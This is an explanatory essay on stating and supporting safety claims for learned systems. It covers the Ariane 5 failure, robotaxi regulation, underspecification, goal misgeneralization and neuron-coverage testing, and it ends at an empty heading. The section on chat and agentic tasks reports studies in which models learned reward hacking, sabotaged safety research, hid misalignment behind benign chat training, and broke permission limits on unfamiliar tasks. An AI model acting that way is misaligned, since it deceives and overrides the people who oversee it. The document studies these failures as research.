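# Claiming safety for situations training never exercised

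## Stating which situations a safety claim covers

Safety assurance means showing that a system is safe enough for its intended use. This is harder for systems that learn from examples, such as the software that drives a robotaxi or the language model behind a chatbot, because developers train and test them on a finite set of situations and then release them into a world that contains others. Anyone who calls such a system safe is also making a claim about those other situations, so the claim has to state which of them it covers.

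### Ariane 5 flight 501

This problem predates machine learning. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence and at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the measurements to the main computer. The unit and its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where they had worked well.

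One routine in that software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that launch teams could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it to keep the software consistent with Ariane 4's.

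The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, called the "horizontal bias", and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded that limit, so the conversion raised an error and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required for any error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down about a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side to correct a deviation that had not happened.

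Ariane 4 could not have failed this way, because in its first 40 seconds it never gained enough horizontal speed to bring the value near the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster. A thousand more successful flights of Ariane 4 would have given no evidence about the overflow.

Engineers had considered this type of error. They identified seven variables at risk, protected four, and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent and reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

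The supplier tested the unit against environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 called for, but because of that decision, nobody ran it through an Ariane 5 countdown and flight. Engineers could have run the missing test on the ground, with a turntable and simulated accelerometer signals, and the Board concluded that it would have exposed the failure. The project missed a second opportunity in 1992, when it chose to use a software stand-in instead of the real unit in its simulations of complete flights, partly because the unit already counted as fully qualified. The Board accepted the arguments for this choice as technically valid but still saw "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the accident, engineers fed the real trajectory to the software and reproduced the failure. The European Space Agency acknowledged in *Ariane 501* (1996), its statement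 on the findings, that the tests had been "not sufficiently representative".

### Distributions, domains and the safety case

A few terms, which also apply to learned systems, let us state exactly what went wrong. A *situation* is a set of states of the world and the system that call for the same kind of response. The definition includes the system's own state because flight 501 failed when horizontal speed built up quickly while the alignment routine was still running, and either condition alone would have been harmless. A situation is *exercised* if the system met it often enough in training or testing for developers to have shaped or observed its behaviour there.

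The *training distribution* describes how often each situation occurs in the data a system learns from. The *test distribution* describes how often each occurs in the system's tests, and the *operating distribution* how often each occurs in real use. The *support* of a distribution is the set of situations with nonzero probability. Ariane 5's flight path was at the centre of the operating distribution but outside the support of the inertial unit's test distribution.

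Developers of driving systems explicitly define the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which they designed a system, and call this its *operational design domain*. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), described a draft UN technical regulation that would require manufacturers to specify this domain, including its geographic limits, road conditions, lighting and surrounding traffic. Also central to the draft is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

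A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). At least one of the legal instruments is still pending. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft regulation that will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

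### Rare, absent and unforeseen situations

In a hypothetical town, a driverless shuttle has completed 1,000,000 trips on a fixed route without a failure, meaning a collision that injures someone. On 50 of those trips, or one in 20,000, a road worker used hand signals to wave the shuttle through a red light or hold it back at a green one. The route also runs through an underpass that could flood but never did during those trips.

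The contradictory hand signals are *rare in the data*. The shuttle has encountered them 50 times, and an assessor can look up what it did each time. The only difficulty is that 50 is a small sample.

A flooded underpass is *foreseen but absent*. The developers know to ask about it and can stage it on a test track or in simulation, but the trip record contains no example of the shuttle responding to one. The record also does not establish that the underpass cannot flood, because a finite sample can omit situations that are in the support of the distribution that produced it.

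*Unforeseen* situations are those nobody has listed. No one can look them up or stage them, and no one can give a current example, since naming one makes it foreseen.

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the equipment, makes a related division. Burton and Herd (2023) explain in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that the standard separates known from unknown "triggering conditions", circumstances that bring out a latent weakness in the system. Developers try to find as many of these conditions as they can and make them safe, so that few unknown ones remain. The aim is useful, but the division is coarse. A flood that the developers have only thought of and a hand signal that the shuttle has met 50 times can both count as known, although the evidence about them is very different.

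Whether a situation counts as foreseen also depends on who is foreseeing it. The engineers of Ariane 5 had predicted its flight path and had analysed the overflow as a possible error, but apparently nobody connected the two. A team that keeps its expected conditions in one document and its software assumptions in another can know both facts that make a situation dangerous and still fail to foresee it.

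### The overall rate and its terms

Suppose an assessor sorts every trip into exactly one situation, with combinations (a flood *and* a worker directing traffic) as separate entries. The overall failure rate is then a sum:

$$F=\sum_s p(s)\,f(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs in operation, and $f(s)$ is how often the system fails when it does. Burton and Herd use the same weighting to define an "acceptably safe" learned system. The probability of a correct output, with each input weighted by its probability in the operational design domain, must meet the acceptance criterion. They add that nobody can fully characterise that input distribution for something as complex as driving. A failure rate measured on test samples is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how closely the mix of situations in the samples matches the mix on the road.

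A system's overall failure rate can change without any change to the system. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an autonomous vehicle in one city across the seasons. In its numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of the total in autumn and winter and 9 per cent in spring and summer. If the vehicle failed in one adverse scenario per 1,000 and in no others, its overall failure rate would be 1.4 per 10,000 scenarios in the colder months and 0.9 in the warmer ones, with the same roads and software. This is why the paper models the domain as a probability distribution over scenarios and not just as a set of permitted conditions, which would leave out the probability of each scenario, $p(s)$.

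The other consequence matters more for anyone reading a safety claim. A claim about the sum can be true while one term is terrible. Imagine a second shuttle, worse than the town's, that injures someone in one out of every ten encounters with contradictory hand signals and drives perfectly otherwise. Its overall rate is

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

per trip. An operator could truthfully claim fewer than one injury collision per 100,000 trips. The road worker would have good reason to object.

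No term can exceed the sum, so $f(s)$ is at most $F/p(s)$. With $F$ below 1 in 100,000 and $p(s)$ at 1 in 20,000, the overall claim guarantees that worker only a failure rate below one in five at hand signals. The guarantee weakens as the situation gets rarer. For a situation that arises once in 200,000 trips, the limit is 2. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the shuttle could fail every time and the overall claim would still hold.

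Handling every hand signal correctly also doesn't show that a shuttle is safe overall, because hand signals occur on only one trip in 20,000 and its performance on the other trips still has to be established. Statisticians can derive an upper bound on a failure rate from a run without failures, but they need to know whether the rate covers all trips or only those with hand signals, because the shuttle has made a million trips in total and only 50 with hand signals.

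Regulators ask for both kinds of claim, about overall risk and about individual scenarios. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. As issued, it offers an indicative criterion for overall risk of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation. It also sets requirements for individual scenarios. For instance, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. A manufacturer cannot offset a failure in one of these scenarios with better driving in others.

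In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after at least 13 instances of cars driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Waymo kept its service on surface streets running as normal, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In effect, the company withdrew its safety claim for some situations and kept it for others, which is possible only if the claim distinguishes between them.

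### The form of a well-stated claim

"The shuttle is safe" does not distinguish anything. A version that someone could check would read:

> Over the next twelve months, version 4.1 of the shuttle's software will cause an injury collision on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the town-route trips where a worker's hand signals contradict the traffic light. We are 95 per cent confident of this.

The numbers are illustrative, and nothing yet supports them. But the claim names a system version, the situations, a kind of harm, a rate, a level of confidence and a period. These parts closely match what a claim must contain under IEEE's *Adoption of ISO/IEC 15026-2:2011* (2011), a standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases. The standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with limits on the property's value, on the uncertainty and on the conditions in which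 the claim applies. The claim must also identify the relevant versions and state the consequences where these matter. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2011) lists that edition as withdrawn and replaced by a 2022 one, but its list of requirements is still a good check on a draft claim.

The rate and the confidence level are easy to get wrong. A rate needs a denominator, because 1 in 1,000 *encounters* with contradictory hand signals is 1 in 20 million *trips*, and a reader who confuses the two is off by a factor of 20,000. The confidence level describes the assessor's evidence, so 95 per cent confidence does not mean that the shuttle gets it right 95 per cent of the time.

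The 2011 standard made it optional to state the period a claim covers. This seems too lenient for learned systems, because readers of a claim with no version or end date have to guess when it stopped applying. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count a software update, a retrained model, a new city and a new season as changes of context that make the relevance of old evidence uncertain. Burton and Herd likewise warn that assumptions about the environment can become invalid over time.

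The standard also requires the supporting material, taken together, to cover all the conditions in the claim. On Ariane 5 this was hard to check, because the inertial unit's specification did not mention the operating restrictions that its software imposed. The Inquiry Board thought that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. If the unit's restrictions had been declared, an engineer could have compared them with the Ariane 5 trajectory and seen that they were incompatible.

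## Asking what training settles about situations it did not contain

A safety claim can precisely specify a situation that did not occur in training. Whether anyone can support the claim depends on what determines the model's behaviour in situations its training data do not cover.

### Why an absent situation adds nothing to the loss

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce a *loss*, which is the average penalty for its errors on the training data. A *policy* is the rule that gives the model's response to each situation. If policy $\pi$ incurs an average penalty $\ell(\pi,s)$ in situation $s$, and that situation makes up a share $p_{\text{train}}(s)$ of the training data, the loss is

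$$L(\pi)=\sum_s p_{\text{train}}(s)\,\ell(\pi,s)$$

This sum has the same form as the overall failure rate but uses training frequencies instead of operating frequencies. If a situation never occurs in training, its frequency is zero, so its term is zero whatever the policy does there. Two policies that differ only in that situation therefore have the same loss.

Suppose the developers of the town shuttle use the records of its 1,000,000 trips to train a new version to decide when to enter the underpass. On 400 of those trips a stopped vehicle blocked the way, and on none of them was there a flood. Two policies fit the records perfectly:

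| Underpass | Trips in the records | Right response | Policy A: stop for vehicles and deep water | Policy B: stop for vehicles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 999,600 | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Blocked by a vehicle | 400 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Flooded | 0 | Stop | Stop | **Drive** |

If each wrong decision adds 1 point to a policy's loss, policy B's mistake in a flood adds 0 × 1 = 0, because the records contain no floods. Testing on trips held back from the same records can't distinguish the two policies, and neither can another million dry trips.

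Training still produces some response to a flood. The same parameters govern every response, so an adjustment that helps with stopped vehicles may also change what the shuttle would do in deep water. The change depends on the model's structure, its initial parameter values and what it learned elsewhere. A model that had already learned from pictures of flooded roads might end up close to policy A. If the developers also penalise complicated rules, they may push it towards B, which is simpler.

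Mistakes in rare situations sometimes add too little to the loss to guarantee that training corrects them. Hand signals contradict the traffic light on one trip in 20,000, so a policy that gets every one of them wrong adds only 0.00005 to its average loss. If the developers stop training once the loss is within 0.0001 of the best possible, they could end up with that policy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for systems that learn from rewards. If the situations that would expose a wrong goal make up a smaller share of training than the optimiser's tolerance, some policy that pursues the wrong goal still counts as near-optimal. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not whether training will find it.

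### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The problem also occurs outside neural networks, and their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of an epidemic, the disease spreads at a rate $\beta$ and people stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. Infections initially grow at 0.2 per day both for a disease with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and for one with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. But the first peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5 per cent.

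To look for the same effect in image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the same data. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test images the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would have been choosing more or less at random for pixelated images.

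The wider spread between copies is the sign of underspecification, because it means arbitrary choices in training determined how well each copy performed. The fall in accuracy could have come from harder images alone.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system intended for clinics. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. For two of the models, stated confidence agreed with results to nearly the same degree on the four familiar cameras, but to markedly different degrees on the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but the increase in variation was larger than the researchers would expect from sample size alone.

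### Learning the wrong goal

Retraining with different seeds can reveal behavior that the training data left undetermined, but it can also miss the problem, because every copy may generalize in the same wrong way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places.

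The agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, just as policies A and B had the same loss. The result was consistent across several random seeds. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't simply heading for the wall.

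Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that just kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50 per cent. Nearly all the agent's coins were ones it happened to run into, and its small advantage probably came from avoiding hazards. The researchers were promoting their company's own remedy and scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, later found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

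Greater variety in training helps if it separates the two goals. The 100,000 levels varied a great deal in layout, but going right always led to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level, because even this limited variation meant that going right no longer always led to the coin.

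The 2 per cent figure doesn't hold for other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three new maze games and found that standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels separated the goals in two games, and about 1 per cent in the third. Fewer of these levels were usually enough when they trained on the levels with the highest *regret*, meaning those where the agent's score fell furthest short of the best possible. If no levels that separate the goals ever arise, this method works only if the software can create them, for instance by editing existing levels, and if the reward is correct there too.

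### From chat to agentic tasks

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Much of their safety training consists of short conversations, but many people use them as *agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or code editor. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind this practice. The first is that good behaviour in training carries over when developers add the *scaffold*, the software through which a model uses tools. The second is that it carries over to real-world situations.

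In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which provides evidence against the first assumption. They trained models on coding tasks that a model could cheat on, and the models learned to *reward hack*, or earn the reward without doing the work. The models also became *misaligned* more broadly, acting against their developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research. The researchers then used chat-like prompts for standard safety training, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, this training produced good behaviour in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks.

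If the safety training contained only chat-like prompts, its loss gave zero weight to agentic tasks, so earlier training, including the reward hacking, could still determine behaviour on those tasks. This may explain the result, but the loss did not make it inevitable, since the good behaviour could also have spread from chat to agentic tasks.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) measured how far later training can hide a problem. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to cause broader misalignment, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers to standard test questions almost disappeared. When the researchers also asked for answers formatted as Python code, like the insecure code it was trained on, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41 per cent.

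The gap was much wider when they mixed insecure code and benign chat in a single round of training. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when prompted in the coding format, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 per cent of the time. On the standard questions, the rates stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even in mixtures with 90 per cent insecure code. The researchers describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial, and it compares prompt formats, not chat with agentic tasks. It still supports the point that a model can behave well on one type of prompt and misbehave on another.

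In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently replicated the link between reward hacking and broader misalignment in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They also tried to prevent this misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed this view in interviews, even under adversarial questioning. Yet after it learned to reward hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment scale, depending on the training run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The model's interview answers did not predict how it would respond to further training.

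*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives reason to be less pessimistic. Models trained for safety on agentic tasks with simulated tools kept 84 per cent of their safety gains after further training for helpfulness. Because the safety training was itself agentic, this shows that good behaviour can last in the setting where a model learned it, but not whether it transfers from chat to other settings.

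*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measured transfer between types of agentic task. The researchers trained two models only on reporting tasks, one to complete the work and the other to complete it while staying within its permissions. On reporting tasks, the second model committed no violations in 48 attempts where its permissions were restricted. On resource-allocation tasks, which neither model had trained on, it broke the restrictions for gain in 27.4 per cent of 62 runs, against 45.2 per cent for the first model. The safety training therefore transferred only in part, and the record of no violations on familiar tasks would have been a very poor estimate of the rate on unfamiliar ones.

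Transfer can also do harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, so a developer who checked every example would have found nothing wrong. The researchers then tested the models in contexts where the same behaviour would be inappropriate. The share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 per cent.

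### When old results apply to new conditions

Sometimes an assessor can carry old results over to new conditions with simple arithmetic. If the failure rate $f(s)$ within each situation stays the same and only the mix of situations changes, the new overall rate is

$$F_{\text{new}}=\sum_s p_{\text{old}}(s)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s)}{p_{\text{old}}(s)}\,f(s)$$

The fraction is a weight that corrects for the change in frequency. Suppose the town plans major roadworks, and contradictory hand signals become twenty times as common, rising from one trip in 20,000 to one in 1,000. Each of the shuttle's 50 recorded encounters then counts twenty times as much. The estimate is legitimate, though it still rests on only 50 encounters. (Importance sampling, a method for testing rare events, uses the same correction.)

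Floods had a frequency of zero in the old conditions, so calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Reweighting therefore requires that every situation that can occur in the new conditions had a nonzero probability in the old ones. Statisticians call this condition *overlap* or positivity, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the failures they studied as a lack of it.

Learning theory offers a way to say something without complete overlap. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007 for a model $h$ that chooses between two answers:

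$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\le R_{\text{old}}(h)+d_1+\Delta$$

Here $R$ is the model's error rate. The distance $d_1$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same set of inputs. The last term, $\Delta$, measures how much the correct answers differ between the two settings.

Suppose the underpass starts to flood on one trip in 1,000 and nothing else changes. Then $d_1$ is 0.002. Even if the shuttle made no errors before and $\Delta$ is zero, the bound allows an error on one trip in 500, which is 200 times the limit in a claim of fewer than one failure per 100,000 trips. For the flooded trips alone, $d_1$ is 2, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound gives no information.

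A refined version counts only those differences between the distributions on which two candidate models could disagree. It can be much tighter, and for suitably limited classes of model, engineers can estimate this distance from unlabelled inputs, such as pictures of floods without the correct responses. But it can't support the safety claim for the shuttle, because policies A and B are both candidates and they disagree about floods.

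Any such bound also needs an assumption about how the correct answers in the old and new settings are related, and data from the old setting can't confirm that assumption. Suppose two towns have identical records of dry trips. When the underpass floods in one town, the water is deep and the shuttle should stop. In the other, the water is never more than a few centimetres deep, and the shuttle should drive on because stopping would block the road to the hospital. If the two floods look the same on the shuttle's cameras and no one adds information about depth, a training procedure that receives only the dry records has no basis for treating the towns differently, and whichever response it produces will be wrong in one of them.

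The formal impossibility results are stronger. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* explains that the error in the new setting can be one half or more, no better than a coin toss, even when the correct answers follow the same rule in both settings and the refined distance between the inputs is small.

### What would justify relying on generalization

These theorems rule out a guarantee from the training data alone, but they don't imply that a model will fail. Large models often do well on inputs they weren't trained on. Most long prompts to a chatbot don't appear word for word in its training data, but the chatbot usually handles them because they are new inputs in situations that training exercised, so they call for a familiar kind of response.

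Larger models also tend to cope better with changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues tested a bigger image classifier, first trained on a much larger set of pictures. It scored 55.5 per cent on the heavily pixelated images, where ResNet-50 averaged 19.7. On photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, it scored 52.0 per cent against ResNet-50's 25.9. Retrained copies of the bigger model still differed from one another several times more on these tests than on the ordinary test.

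Good performance on new tasks may be weak evidence of safety on those tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to copy a stronger one that was using customer-management software. In one version the stronger model followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it ignored them. On the training tasks, the small model copied both about equally well, with errors of 16.5 for the safe version and 15.8 for the unsafe one. On new tasks, the error rose to 25.9 for the safe version but only 16.9 for the unsafe one.

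The researchers found a much larger gap with a simulated quadcopter. On the destinations it had trained on, its error was below 1 whether or not it had to avoid forbidden areas. On new destinations, its error was 25 when it could ignore those areas and 145 when it had to avoid them. The researchers argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour that ignores safety. For example, a small change of destination may barely alter the direct route but force the safe route round the other side of a forbidden area. They proved a version of this for a class of simple control problems, under technical conditions that don't guarantee a gap in every case. They studied only systems that learn by imitation, so other training methods might do better.

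Anyone who relies on generalization in a particular case therefore needs evidence about the safety property itself, in conditions like those of the intended use. One good way to get it is to deliberately leave a type of situation out of training and then measure the model's behaviour in that situation, as in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. The result is informative if the omitted situation differs from the training data at least as much as the situation in the claim does. For an agent, developers can also isolate the effect of the scaffold. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a paired test on fund transfers, in which the model receives the same prompts and safety policies with and without access to tools.

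For the shuttle, the developers could train several copies with different seeds and run them through staged floods. If some stop and others drive on, the training data did not determine how the shuttle responds to floods. If all of them stop, that is better evidence, but the CoinRun agents also agreed with one another, so the developers would need to find out what makes the copies stop. They could stage floods without the warning signs, barriers or stationary cars that usually accompany deep water, and vary the light and the depth. A copy that stops only when a barrier is present is responding to the barrier rather than the water.

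## Measuring what testing has covered

Developers who stage floods to test the shuttle have to decide when they have tried enough different ones. They usually measure *coverage*, the share of items on a chosen list that testing has reached. The list can contain lines of code, parts of a neural network or driving conditions. Coverage depends on the list, so the same thousand tests can score 100 per cent against one list and 3 per cent against another.

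### Code coverage

Suppose a hand-written rule made the shuttle brake if it was moving and there was an obstacle or deep water ahead. *Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. A single test with a moving shuttle, an obstacle and deep water triggers the braking command, so it runs every statement in the rule. *Branch coverage* also requires a test in which the shuttle does not brake.

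These measures can miss an obvious mistake. The rule has the form (A or B) and C. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, from the testing company Verifysoft, uses the same expression to show that two tests can give each condition and the whole rule both possible values. One test has all three conditions true, and the other has all three false. If the programmer forgot about water (B) and wrote "A and C", the shuttle would still pass both tests.

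*Modified condition/decision coverage* is stricter. It requires tests in which each condition changes the result on its own while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Obstacle | Deep water | Moving | Correct rule | Rule without water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake | Brake |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Don't brake | Don't brake |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Brake | **Don't brake** |
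| 4 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake | Don't brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 2 and 3 only in the water, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the shuttle is moving. The mistake shows up in test 3.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen write in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that tests of safety-critical airliner software must achieve this type of coverage. Many developers in an industry survey thought the cost exorbitant. Yet the measure only tracks whether conditions are true or false, not the sizes of the numbers a program handles. The instruction that overflowed on Ariane 5 would have counted as covered because it had run on every Ariane 4 flight.

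Code coverage is an almost worthless measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program multiplies and adds in the same order for a flooded underpass as for a dry one, and the difference in behaviour comes from the numbers that the network learned. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code for each of 15 networks, whose tasks included recognizing images and steering a car.

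### Neuron coverage and its successors

*DeepXplore* proposed a different list. A neural network consists of connected units called *neurons*, each of which calculates a number from the outputs of earlier ones. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that a set of tests $T$ activates:

$$\text{coverage}(T)=\frac{\text{number of neurons with output above } t \text{ for some input in } T}{\text{number of neurons in the network}}$$

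In the paper's illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, for a coverage of 62.5 per cent. The ten inputs that had run all the code activated at most 34 per cent of the neurons in any of the 15 networks, and only 0.3 per cent in one. There was also some evidence that the measure tracks real differences between inputs. In a network that reads handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, compared with about 46 for images of different digits.

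*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage in software testing. A statement either runs or doesn't, but a neuron counts as covered only if its activation exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues measured the language model LLaMA-2 on one set of inputs and found coverage of 97, 60 and 37 per cent at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100 per cent coverage, and reports that unusual inputs could still produce new behaviour after coverage was complete.

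Later measures use more detailed lists of what to cover. For *k-multisection coverage*, testers divide the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data into *k* sections and count the sections that the tests reach. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs above or below that range. *Causal coverage* is the share of connections between neurons for which the test results show that one neuron influences the other.

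*Surprise adequacy* measures how far the pattern of outputs across many neurons for a test input lies from the patterns recorded for the training inputs. A flooded underpass might produce a pattern far from any that a dry one produced. To turn these distances into *surprise coverage*, testers choose a lowest and a highest distance, divide the interval between them into buckets and count how many buckets contain at least one test input. If they set the highest distance too low, the most distant inputs fall outside every bucket.

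*Neural coverage* (NLC), a measure from 2023, avoids such choices. It adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary and how strongly they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

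Adding a test can lower the score, so the measure's inventors chose to ignore any test that does, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer can't convert the score into a percentage covered.

### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

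Neuron coverage would be useful for safety if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. Early studies seemed to show this, but their testers were often searching for *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this search, rather than the coverage, probably explained the faults.

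In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with finding more faults. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, using a search that could also favour inputs that activated more neurons. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

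Ren and colleagues studied the question in language models, using harmless noise as a control. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy contained noise that left the model's answer unchanged, such as "Htow" for "How". The other contained a change that made the model answer wrongly, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage responds to errors, the second group should add much more of it than the first.

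Averaged over all models and measures, errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless noise did. On models of the same type as LLaMA-2, harmless noise raised boundary coverage by 21.6 points and errors raised it by 22.1. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage seems to respond to errors, but far too weakly to be used to find them. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

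Coverage worked better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 set-ups it rose as the inputs became more diverse, and in 30 it rose as they became more evenly balanced between categories. A low score can therefore be a sign that a developer's tests are repetitive.

Kim and colleagues caution that a test set's coverage differs from its ability to find faults. A set of only extreme cases may find many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves most ordinary behaviour untested. They also point out that researchers have mostly counted adversarial examples as faults and largely neglected other kinds, such as programming mistakes and ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. This is a fair criticism of the studies, but it gives no reason to think that a network with 95 per cent neuron coverage has few faults left.

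### Combinations of conditions

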